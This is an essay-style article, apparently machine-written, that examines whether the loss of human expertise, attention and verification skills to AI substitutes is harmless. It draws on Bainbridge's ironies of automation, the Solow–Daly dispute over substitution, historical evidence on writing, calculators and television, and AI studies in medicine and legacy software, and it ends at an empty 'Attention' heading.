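# Whether AI substitution makes the depletion of human reserves harmless

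## What human reserves are and when losing them would do no harm

A human reserve is the spare expertise, attention or capacity for verification that people draw on when ordinary arrangements fail. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the routine work through which people used to build and maintain these reserves. Researchers disagree about whether losing them does any harm, and the answer depends on what AI can do in people's place and when it fails.

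Suppose the doctors at a radiology clinic have read chest scans for some years with a program that marks suspicious areas. They read more scans in a day than before and miss fewer tumours. One morning the network is down, or the supplier has withdrawn the product, and the doctors have to read the day's scans without the program. What happens to the patients depends on how well the older doctors still read unaided and whether the younger ones ever learned to.

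The doctors' ability to read scans unaided is the clinic's reserve. The program is a substitute, meaning a tool or AI system that does the work a human reserve used to do. Depletion is the shrinking of a reserve through disuse, lack of training or the departure of those who hold it. A fallback is whatever does the job when the usual means fails. If the program failed, the clinic could fall back on its doctors, but using a second program, sending scans to a hospital in the next town or waiting a week might also work. Depletion therefore leaves the clinic worse off in an emergency only if the remaining fallbacks are not as good as the one it lost.

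### Expertise, attention and verification

Expertise is the ability to handle cases that a routine does not cover, such as a scan that resembles nothing in the textbook. Attention here means the spare time and alertness to notice trouble before anyone asks about it. Verification is checking whether a claim, a piece of work or a decision is correct. A clinic can run short of one of these and still have enough of the others. If an AI program lets it halve the number of radiologists, those who stay may be as expert as before but have no time for a second look.

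AI can also demand more attention and checking from people while it relieves them of other work. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) brings together existing research from healthcare, journalism, education, science and defence. It reports that people who supervise several AI systems have a growing number of plausible outputs to check, that medical staff who receive too many warnings begin to ignore them, and that researchers slide into approving AI suggestions without examining them. The paper does not establish how large these effects are.

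Medical writers have names for two ways that individuals lose expertise. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the practice work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms together, along with mis-skilling, the learning of faulty habits from an AI system's mistakes.

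Deskilling happens gradually as a doctor hands tasks to the program. Each choice may be reasonable, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) observes of medical training, but together they wear the skill away. In principle, the doctor can restore it simply by practising again. A never-skilled doctor, however, has no earlier skill to restore. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares such a person to someone who learned to drive with the autopilot always on and first really drives when it switches off. Radiology trainees form their judgment by reading large numbers of ordinary scans, and *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) warns that this judgment may not develop in the same way if AI takes over the routine reading.

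Never-skilling can damage verification as well as expertise. Cottingham (2026) reports a research team's proposal that it works through three processes: the AI supplies the answer, so the student never has to reason towards one; the student does not learn when to trust an output and when to check it; and the student loses the habit of stepping back to notice uncertainty. A doctor who never learned when to trust the AI could know a good deal of medicine and still not know which of its readings to check. This remains a hypothesis. Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, calls never-skilling a risk model and a research agenda, and notes that direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is lacking.

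### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The concern is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined chemical plants, power stations and flight decks where automatic control had replaced manual control. Designers had automated whatever they could, which usually left people to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Her main point was that automation removes the practice people need for the rare cases it leaves to them.

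An experienced operator can move a process from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people easily recall only what they recall often, and classroom teaching does not replace it. Manual operators also used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

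Bainbridge saw a generational problem in this. The automated plants of her day used former manual operators as monitors and were, in her phrase, "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Some forty years later, this problem came to be called never-skilling. She also mentions a plant where the operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. She uses the example to show how much skill matters to the people who have it, but those operators were also keeping up their practice.

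Bainbridge's argument also covers attention and verification. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore installed alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Verification is difficult because plants install computers to make decisions faster, and weigh more factors, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot confirm in real time that the computer is deciding correctly, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

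A radiologist who reads alongside a program still looks at every scan, so she gets some practice that a plant operator doesn't. How much she gets depends on whether she forms an opinion before seeing the program's marks. As clinics let programs clear ordinary scans without a human reader, her job becomes more like the plant operator's.

### Why depletion escapes notice

A clinic's managers track scans read, waiting times and missed diagnoses, all of which measure doctors and AI working together. These figures can improve every year while the doctors get worse at reading scans without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) distinguishes the person with AI, who is often more capable, from the person alone, who may be less capable than before, though field evidence for the second claim is thin and contested. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the most visible kind of skill harm, because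 doctors who once did well on assessments begin to do badly. But this decline is visible only if someone assesses the doctors without AI, and trainees who never learned the skill would show no decline because they have no better earlier results.

Withdrawing the AI does not undo the loss either. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations tend to expect human capability to return by itself once a system is gone, and that standard evaluations measure error rates and disparities but overlook lost capability. The argument is plausible but mostly conceptual. Frimpong discusses a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, but concedes that any lasting effect on its recruiters is inferred without documentary evidence.

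National accounts can also miss depletion. In his lecture *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, the economist Robert Solow (1992) asks the listener to imagine two economies with the same gross output. One wears out half of its plant and equipment in producing it, the other a tenth. Only a deduction for wear shows which economy is doing better. In *A further critique of growth economics*, the ecological economist Herman Daly (2013) complains that a country which fells and sells its entire forest in a year counts all the proceeds as income, although most of the forest was capital that it needed for later years. Similarly, when a clinic cancels its sessions in unaided reading, the hours it saves appear at once as productivity, but no account records the skill that its staff did not develop.

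### Whether one kind of capital can replace another

Solow and Daly agreed that accounts should show depletion but disagreed about how far a society can make up for it. The question about human reserves is a specific case of their dispute.

Solow held that people value most natural resources for their usefulness, so a generation may use up oil if it leaves later generations something else that lets them live as well. He counted education and skills among the things a society passes on. By that reasoning, a society could also run down a human skill if it replaced it with something equally productive. Solow made an exception for unique things such as Yosemite, which people want to keep for their own sake. Some doctors may value reading scans in that way, but that does not affect whether patients come to harm.

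Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, a history of the controversy, sets out the equation behind Solow's position:

Q = K^α × R^β × L^γ, where α + β + γ = 1

Q is output, K is produced capital such as machinery, R is the flow of natural resources and L is labour. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, for example, halving the flow of resources cuts output by about 7 per cent, and 26 per cent more capital restores it. Each further halving requires another 26 per cent increase in capital. Output per unit of resource can therefore rise without limit, as long as capital keeps growing. Solow showed that, with a constant population, a steady level of consumption can last forever if and only if α is greater than β.

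The equation also gives zero output when R is zero. If K stands for AI and R for human expertise, even this optimistic model allows the reserve to shrink a great deal but not to disappear.

Daly thought the equation was wrong about the physical world. He saw capital and resources as complements, so each is of little use without the other and the scarcer one limits production. More cooks and ovens do not turn one pound of ingredients into a ten-pound cake. Resilience's *What is the limiting factor?* (2012) gives the example of fishing, where the number of boats once limited the catch and the number of fish left in the sea now does. Daly added that machines are made from natural resources, and that a thing can hardly replace what it is made from. This last argument matters most for AI, because AI systems learn from what people have written, labelled and decided.

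Beckerman, in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability', Sir?*, accused Daly of confusing different senses of "complement" and "substitute". In a direct exchange in 1997, Joseph Stiglitz, who had developed similar models, said these were meant for the next 50 to 60 years and that output should be measured as the value of services, not in physical units. Couix concludes that neither side proved its claim. Solow and Stiglitz used "substitution" for several mechanisms that their equations did not contain, while Daly and his teacher Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen never explained how a limit on matter and energy becomes a limit on economic value.

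Human reserves also differ from oil in that skills fade when people stop using them, a difference neither model captures. Practice renews a skill, which makes a human reserve easier to maintain than an oilfield, but a society can lose the skill without anyone deciding to give it up.

### Four conditions for harmless depletion

General theory cannot say whether a particular substitute is good enough. The loss of a human reserve would do no harm if four conditions held together:

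1. The substitute does the job as well as the people did.
2. It is available when people need it.
3. Its failures do not coincide with the need for a fallback.
4. It does not itself depend on the reserve it replaces.

In a clinic, a program does the job as well as radiologists only if it can also read the unusual scans, since those are what the reserve was for. Average results can mislead. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some read meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and years of experience did not predict which ones. The program must also be available, and even an excellent one is no help when the network is down. The backup must not fail at the same time as the program, so a second program adds little protection if it goes down in the same outage or misreads the same scans. If the program's makers rely on radiologists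 to label new images whenever scanners or diseases change, a clinic that stops training radiologists will eventually have a worse program too. When a condition fails, the harm still depends on the stakes, and is greater for a suspected stroke than for a routine scan that can wait a week.

People who expect little harm rely mainly on the substitute's quality and on history. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* cites a growing number of publications in which AI, or clinicians working with it, outperform clinicians alone, and *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* recalls the fear in the 1960s that calculators in schools would destroy children's mathematical skills. Critics can accept both points for everyday work and still doubt that the other three conditions hold. Frimpong gives reasons to doubt availability, since vendors, regulators, courts and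 cost-cutting managers all shut down AI systems. Bainbridge's operators took over when the process was already abnormal, which gives reason to doubt that failure and need are separate. Critics of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, raise the same doubt about using one AI system to back up another. Economists who model knowledge collapse, a state in which people stop producing the shared knowledge on which good decisions depend, make a point similar to Daly's about machines and resources. Others take a middle position and would keep a partial reserve, a deliberately maintained minimum of human capacity smaller than the one the substitute replaced.

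## The argument from writing, calculators and television

People have worried about losing human reserves before, usually when a new tool took over work they had done in their heads. Critics expected writing to ruin memory, calculators to ruin arithmetic and television to ruin children's minds. Sceptics about the present worry point out that some of these capacities did shrink and that little harm followed. Few people today could confidently recite an epic or do long division on paper, and hardly anyone would give up books or calculators to get those skills back. Sceptics expect the loss of skills to AI to do just as little harm.

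The argument has also been used in debates over regulation. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) called the alarm over generative AI another "tech panic" and advised policymakers to wait until the hysteria had died down before making new rules for the technology.

A run of false alarms makes the next one less credible. But whether AI is a similar case depends on whether the earlier losses really did so little damage and, if so, why.

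### Why people might not miss a lost skill

In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the academic blogger carlolc argues that when people lose a skill, they have usually stopped needing it. Calculators made people worse at long division, but they also removed the reason to do it by hand, so nobody lost an ability they had a use for. carlolc applies the same reasoning to AI. If an AI system does a task reliably, people no longer need to do it themselves. If it doesn't, they still need the skill and have a reason to learn it, because a student who can't catch the system's mistakes hands in bad work and gets bad marks.

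The dilemma works well for tasks where rare failures matter little. But if doctors stop practising reading scans because a radiology program does it well, they may get no warning that their skill has declined until the program fails. carlolc recognises this problem and makes an exception for emergencies, in which people need a skill sooner than they could learn it. The essay makes another exception for early schooling, when some habits form most easily. carlolc expects both exceptions to be narrow, so much of the disagreement about AI is over how many jobs involve such emergencies.

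Sceptics also hold that freed effort moves elsewhere. According to carlolc, calculators let people shift their attention from sums to harder mathematics, and AI will let them shift from producing work to judging it. Some critics reply that nobody can judge work they could not have produced. carlolc offers as counterexamples the football coach who was a mediocre player and the editor who could never write a novel. Producing work is one way to learn judgment, but students can also learn it if someone makes them judge work and corrects their mistakes.

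If that is right, people could still check work after they had stopped doing it themselves, but they would need to keep practising judgment and often find out when they were wrong. Coaches and editors do this throughout their careers. The plant operators Bainbridge described had little chance to, because they watched a display on which almost nothing happened.

One reader of the essay objected that a machine for lifting weights does not remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. On this view, writing an essay exercises the mind in general, so people who stop will get worse at other things too. Research on training gives the sceptics some support. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. Practising a mental task generally makes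 people better at that task but changes their basic abilities little. Cash and colleagues infer that those abilities may also resist damage when people hand tasks to AI. They caution, however, that schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, and that nobody knows what decades of reliance on AI would do.

This is reassuring about general intelligence but less so about human reserves, which are mostly particular skills. Cash and colleagues expect that people who hand a task over entirely will lose the skill for it or never acquire it.

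A third defence is that the person has lost nothing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another character, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked. They limit this argument to tools that, like Otto's notebook, are always at hand, easy to consult and trusted by the user. Otto also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but they were less sure that this condition was necessary.

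Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending minds with generative AI* (2025). *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a review much more worried about AI than he is, summarises his argument that humans have always been "hybrid thinking systems", so it is a mistake to measure a mind by what the brain does alone. Clark's example is the board game Go, where human players became more inventive after AI systems revealed new strategies, and explored neglected parts of the game instead of merely copying the machine. This is encouraging, but Go players compete without AI. They had learned from the system and still had to choose every move themselves, which gave them practice that people lose when they let AI do a job for them.

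The extended mind thesis also supports sceptics less than it seems to. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, then taking it away damages his memory. Clark and Chalmers themselves suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. So the theory explains why a person with a dependable tool is no less capable, but it also implies that losing the tool leaves that person badly off. Much of what AI produces would also fail the conditions that Otto's notebook meets, because the user has never seen it before and should not accept it automatically. Clark therefore calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning care over what people let into their thinking.

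Distributed cognition, a theory related to the extended mind, fits the clinic better. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind, which concerns one person's thinking, with distributed cognition, which concerns how people, tools and established practices share mental work. Under distributed cognition, the question is whether the clinic as a whole can still read scans after it loses one of its parts.

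### Orben's cycle of technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) explains why such fears keep coming back, using radio as one example. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied several hundred children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Within a few decades hardly anyone worried about radio, and parents worried instead about comics, television, video games and finally social media.

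Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A new technology spreads among the young, and adults link it to a troubling change already under way in society. Politicians take up the cause, which easily wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new device harms children, and only slowly get to which children, what content and how much. Before they have finished, another technology arrives and everyone turns to it.

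Sceptics can conclude from this that alarm about a new technology is poor evidence of harm, since people raise it almost regardless of the facts. But the end of an alarm is equally poor evidence of safety, because people can also get used to a harmful tool. Orben says that people moved on in each of these cases, but not because evidence had calmed them. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. His work helped to bring in restrictive laws, but adolescent aggression remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and music. Orben also cites the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become visible, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that changing course is slow and expensive.

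Most of the panics on her list also have little to do with human reserves. Critics of novels, radio and comics feared addiction, violence and bad morals. Comic books did not take over work that skilled people used to do. Writing and calculators are better comparisons with AI because each took over a mental task.

### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will stop exercising their memories and rely on written marks instead, and that they will read a great deal without being taught, so they will seem to know much while mostly knowing nothing. Socrates adds that a reader who has a question about a text can only reread the same words.

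An article in New Scientist traces the modern worry about cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool, back to at least Socrates. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change* compares the fear that writing would displace memory with the fear that AI will displace thinking. However, the *Phaedrus* contains two predictions, and they had different outcomes.

People kept training their memories after they learned to write. Greek and Roman students of rhetoric pictured the points of a speech as objects placed around an imagined building, then walked through the building in their minds. The historian Frances Yates traced this technique from antiquity to the seventeenth century in *The Art of Memory* (1966). Literate people maintained and even refined the skill that writing was supposed to destroy, and it lost its place in education only gradually, after printing had made books common.

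Writing did displace some kinds of memory. In the 1930s the scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded singers in Yugoslavia, many of them unable to read, who could perform epics thousands of lines long. The singers composed the poems as they sang, using phrases and scenes absorbed over years of listening, rather than reciting them from memory. Lord reported in *The Singer of Tales* (1960) that singers who learned from printed songbooks came to regard a song as a fixed text to memorise, and could no longer compose in the old way. Thamus was right about this sort of loss, but it left few people in danger. Books preserved more than any singer could, and they were kept in many places, so a fire in one library did not destroy the books in others.

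The prediction about false wisdom has proved more accurate. People do repeat things they have read but not understood, and universities still hold seminars and oral examinations partly to check for this. Socrates also complained that writing cannot answer questions. An AI system can, but a reader who cannot judge its first answer may be no better at judging the second.

Greek society once lost the skill of writing. As far as anyone can tell, the Mycenaean Greeks used their script, Linear B, almost entirely to keep palace accounts of goods such as wool, grain, bronze and chariots. Few people wrote it. Judging by the handwriting on the tablets from the palace at Pylos, there were a few dozen. The script disappeared when the palaces fell around 1200 BC, and mainland Greece appears to have had no writing for about four centuries, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Writing survived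 on Cyprus, where people used a related script more widely.

Sceptics can fairly say that the need for writing disappeared along with the skill here too, because without palaces there were no palace accounts to keep. The case also does not involve substitution, because no tool had replaced the scribes. But it does show how a skill can vanish when few people have it and all of them work for the same kind of institution. When the Greeks wanted to write again, they could not recover the skill from their own past. They borrowed a script from their neighbours the Phoenicians, which was possible only because the Phoenicians had not lost theirs at the same time.

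### Calculators

The fear about calculators was specific enough to test. *Let's Bring Calculators Out of the Closet* (1986), an article in a teachers' journal, listed the belief that pupils would not learn "the basics" and that mathematics achievement would decline. It rejected this belief, citing more than 150 studies. It also quoted a writer who found it curious that many people who doubted the value of calculators had no reservations about putting microcomputers in every elementary classroom.

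Hembree and Dessart combined 79 of these studies in a 1986 meta-analysis, and *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000) added 53 more from 1984 onwards. Most of the comparisons were between two groups of pupils who received the same instruction, except that one group used calculators. Ellington separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. This distinction matters for human reserves because tests without calculators measure what pupils can do when the tool is gone.

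She expressed each result as an effect size, the gap between the two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.30 in favour of calculators means that the average pupil who had used a calculator did as well as a pupil at roughly the 62nd percentile of the other group.

| What the test measured | Calculator not allowed in the test | Calculator allowed in the test |
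|---|---|---|
| Computation, low-ability pupils | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Computation, mixed-ability classes | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.32 |
| Problem solving | 0.12 (all pupils) | 0.20 (grades 6–12, excluding low-ability groups) |
| Computation, graphing calculators only | −0.27 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Grasp of concepts, graphing calculators only | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.48 |

Pupils generally did better with a calculator in the test. Without one, most did no worse and low-ability pupils did better, so calculators did not wipe out arithmetic, as people had feared they would.

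Both analyses found exceptions. In Ellington's summary of the earlier work, average pupils gained in paper-and-pencil skills except in the fourth grade (age nine or ten), where calculators made computation worse. This is probably because fourth-graders are still learning the written methods that a calculator replaces. Her own analysis found a significant loss in computation among pupils who had used graphing calculators, but two more studies with null results would have made it insignificant. High-ability pupils also showed a negative average of about 0.31 in computation without calculators, but their results varied so much between studies that she treated the figure as only descriptive. She recommended that pupils in kindergarten and the first two grades use calculators only to experiment and play, and that access increase as they get older.

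The studies offer the least evidence on the questions that matter most for human reserves. A reserve has to last, but Ellington had only four results on whether pupils who had used calculators retained their basic skills when tested later without them. The average effect was −0.14, with a margin of error that included both a moderate loss and a small gain. She had no data on estimation, the check that calculator users need most, which lets them notice when pressing a wrong key has made an answer ten times too large.

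The pupils in these studies received traditional mathematics teaching, with a calculator added to it. A 1982 survey cited by Ellington found that fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers and little more than a third of high-school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons. Few children relied on calculators for arithmetic from the start, partly because teachers shared the fear. The good results show that calculators do little damage to pupils who also learn to calculate without them, but they are not evidence about pupils who never learn, and never-skilling is the greater worry with AI.

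### Television

Television took up hours that people had spent on other activities, rather than replacing a particular skill. Critics feared that whatever those activities had sustained would decline. By the 1980s American children were watching nearly fifteen hours a week. The early research did not support the worst fears. Orben describes a 1961 study which found that television did not make children more aggressive or dominate their lives. The study had little influence on the debate, and in 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* still warned doctors not to play down television's effects merely because straightforward statistical evidence was missing.

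Economists later found better ways to isolate those effects. Comparing families that watch a lot of television with families that watch little is misleading, because the families differ in other ways too. The better studies use accidents of geography and timing that gave some places television earlier than others.

In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro estimated how early television viewing affected American children's later test scores. The American regulator had stopped issuing broadcasting licences between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years after others. Using school test scores from a 1965 national survey, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared pupils who had been small children before television reached their area with pupils who had been small children afterwards. An additional year of television before school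 raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is close to zero, and they could rule out a loss of more than about 0.03. Reading and general knowledge scores improved most among children from homes where English was not the main language and children whose mothers had not finished high school.

Two later studies of commercial television in Europe found less favorable results. In *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (2019), Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed used the uneven spread of cable across Norwegian municipalities to estimate its effects. Boys who grew up with more access to commercial channels scored lower on cognitive tests and were less likely to finish high school. The effect seemed to come from light entertainment, and the estimates were most negative for boys from educated families. Girls' rates of finishing high school did not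 change.

In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei compared Italian towns that received Silvio Berlusconi's private television network in the early 1980s with towns that received it several years later. The network then showed almost nothing but entertainment. In 1994, when Berlusconi first ran for office, towns with early access gave his party more votes, and the difference lasted for five elections. People who had watched the network as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and showed less interest in civic life.

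These results are consistent with the American ones if the effect of television depends on what it shows and what it displaces. A child who heard little English at home could learn from almost any programme in English, while a Norwegian boy from a bookish family had more to lose by watching game shows. On this reading, the question of whether television makes people stupid has no single answer. The evidence of harm in Italy appeared more than thirty years after the broadcasts, long after most people had stopped worrying about television, so it would have been premature to declare the fear refuted in 1990.

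Benjamin Olken's study of Indonesia comes closest to the question of whether a society can lose a reserve without harm. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), he compared Javanese villages where mountains blocked broadcasts with villages that had good reception. People with better reception watched and listened more, took part in fewer social activities and reported less trust in others. He found no difference in discussions at village meetings or in how much money disappeared from a road-building project, although one would expect villages with weaker ties to govern themselves worse.

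So the villages had lost some of their social life, but their public business carried on as before. This is a clear example for the sceptics. However, the meetings and planned road that Olken measured were ordinary business. Neighbours who know and trust one another may matter more after an earthquake or a failed harvest, and his measures would not show whether the villages with more television had become worse at coping with such events.

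### Digital devices in later life

Computers and smartphones are closer to AI than television is, and the first generation to adopt them has now reached the age at which dementia becomes common. Some researchers predicted "digital dementia", a decline in thinking after a lifetime of relying on devices. *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025) tested this against the opposite idea, that using technology helps preserve the mind. It combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, whose average age was about 69 when the studies began.

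Adults who used digital technology had 58 per cent lower odds of cognitive impairment than those who did not, and their rate of cognitive decline was about 26 per cent lower. The result held when Benge and Scullin kept only the best studies. In a brief on the same work, Benge and Scullin (2026) report that the association also remained when they accounted for whether a study had adjusted for wealth, health, social support and the brain's ability to compensate for ageing.

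All of these studies were observational, so they cannot establish that the devices protected anyone. People whose minds are failing may give up their devices because they can no longer manage them. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* found that Americans who stopped shopping online lost memory faster, while those who took up online banking declined more slowly in orientation, which includes knowing the date and where one is. Both findings could arise because devices keep people sharp or because sharp people keep using devices. In a smaller study of about 200 healthy older adults, *Digital Device Use, Risk of Cognitive Impairment, and Cognition*, weekly hours of use did not significantly predict cognition. Cognition was predicted by cognitive reserve, the resilience that the brain builds up through education, work and other stimulating activity.

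The evidence nonetheless counts against the prediction of digital dementia. If devices were causing widespread cognitive decline in older people, such a strong association in the opposite direction would be hard to explain. The data cannot show how people who grow up with such tools fare, because adults in their late sixties had learned to write, calculate and find their way decades before they owned a smartphone. The outcomes were also general, such as cognitive test scores and dementia diagnoses, so a retired radiologist could do well on all of them despite no longer being able to read a scan.

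### How far the record extends to AI

Predictions of general mental decline have been the least accurate, which is a reason to doubt that AI will make people stupid across the board. Predictions that people would lose the particular skill a tool replaced have been more accurate. Epic singers lost their skill when they began using songbooks, and fourth-graders who used calculators got worse at sums. These losses did little harm because the tools were dependable and people could get by without the skill, or because teachers kept teaching it, but each of these reasons is weaker for AI.

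A broken calculator or damaged book doesn't affect the others, but many AI services run on the same few models in shared data centres, so a single fault can reach all their users at once. Calculators also leave little to check, because they do arithmetic correctly if the user presses the right keys. A radiology program can misread a scan even when used properly, and the doctor needs some of the skill it replaced to notice the mistake.

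Schools could go on teaching arithmetic before they handed out calculators because it was a recognisable subject on the timetable, but it is less obvious what they should teach before they hand out AI. *Cognitive Debt* observes that calculators took over arithmetic and satellite navigation took over route-finding, while language models take on open-ended reasoning, writing and analysis. *Outsourcing cognition* adds that notebooks and calculators still needed an active user, whereas an AI system can produce a complete essay for someone who has not thought about the subject. Writing also changed nearly every kind of intellectual work, but it mostly stored what people had already thought.

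The range of work AI can do also weakens the idea that people will put the effort they save into other work. People who no longer had to do sums could go on to harder mathematics because calculators could not do it. If AI can do the harder work as well, people may still find new things to do, but these won't necessarily exercise the skills that a clinic or a power station falls back on.

None of this proves that losing skills to AI will do harm, and the history of earlier tools puts some of the burden of proof on those who predict disaster, especially for everyone. But that history is much weaker evidence against harm in jobs where people must act immediately when the tool fails. Pilots who rely on autopilots are a closer precedent for those jobs than schoolchildren with calculators.

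## The argument that AI can supply expertise, attention and verification

The sceptics' second argument is that a society can lose a human reserve and keep everything the reserve was good for, as long as AI provides the same service. People who go to a clinic, for example, want to know whether they have a tumour, and care little whether a radiologist or a program finds it. This argument does not depend on what happened with writing or television.

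Sceptics add that human reserves were never as good as their defenders suggest. Experts are expensive, need sleep, eventually retire, and mostly live in large cities. A district hospital that never employed a radiologist can only gain from AI, even if a clinic with six would lose something when they stopped practising. The fair comparison is between AI and whoever would otherwise be available on a bad night, which may be a tired junior doctor or nobody. Training people for rare emergencies also costs money that a health service could spend on screening more patients.

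### Expertise

One of the broadest comparisons of AI with specialists is *GDPval* (2025), by Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI. They asked professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to supply tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI system's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. Three months later OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2.

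These results come from a company that sells AI, but the blind grading makes them hard to dismiss. However, they cover ordinary professional work, with the instructions and files supplied in advance, while an expert in an emergency often has to work out what the task is. The average also doesn't show how bad the failures were. Graders classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice that could injure someone. A firm can tolerate that rate if someone competent reads the work before it goes out.

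A study in Kenya gives some support to the claim about access. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians used a language model that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later felt better. The tool gave these clinics a check similar to a senior colleague's review, which few of them could have afforded, but a clinician still had to examine the patient and decide whether the warning made sense.

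Mathematics is the field where AI has come closest to the best specialists. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the subject's most famous prize, said that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to near that of a leading researcher during 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Another mathematician, Alex Kontorovich, wrote that a result OpenAI announced in October would have won a human the medal at once, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

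Some of these achievements look less original on closer inspection. Scientific American reported that the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from two papers that mathematicians published in 2016 and 2019. But specialists also build on earlier papers, and a model that can combine existing ideas would be useful in most fields.

The sceptics' best example may be COBOL, a programming language from 1959 for which the human reserve had already run down. Much of the software behind banks, insurers and government benefits is still written in it, but universities largely stopped teaching it and the people who wrote the systems retired. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that the Social Security Administration had rehired retired employees to maintain its COBOL programs. When unemployment claims surged in April 2020, the governor of New Jersey publicly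 appealed for people who knew the language.

An old COBOL program may contain thousands of rules that nobody wrote down anywhere else, such as how to calculate the pension of a widow who remarried. The language itself is not especially hard to learn, but maintainers have to work out those rules from the code before they can safely change anything. Language models are well suited to this because they can read a long program and describe in English what it does.

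Morgan Stanley, the American bank, built such a tool and began using it in January 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that June that the tool had gone through nine million lines of code in COBOL and other old languages and had saved the bank's developers an estimated 280,000 hours. It turned the old code into written specifications. Developers then wrote the new programs in modern languages themselves, because the tool did not reliably produce efficient code. AI thus supplied the scarce skill of reading old code, and the bank relied on its own staff to write modern code, which was still a common skill.

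If the bank had done nothing, it would have had fewer and fewer people who understood its systems, so even an imperfect substitute was an improvement. But the estimate of hours saved is the bank's own, and it does not show how often the descriptions were wrong. Code can show that a program treats certain accounts differently, but not whether the reason was a regulation or a mistake. A bank can test a rewritten program by comparing the results of the old and new versions on the same past transactions. This catches most errors in everyday cases, but an error in a rule that last applied in the 1990s may go unnoticed until the rule is needed again.

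AI may also help less with old software in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Adopting AI tools raised a developer's output by about 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022. In older collections the estimated gain was 12 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. The company's oldest code was written in Ruby in 2012, so the results may be different for COBOL.

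### Attention

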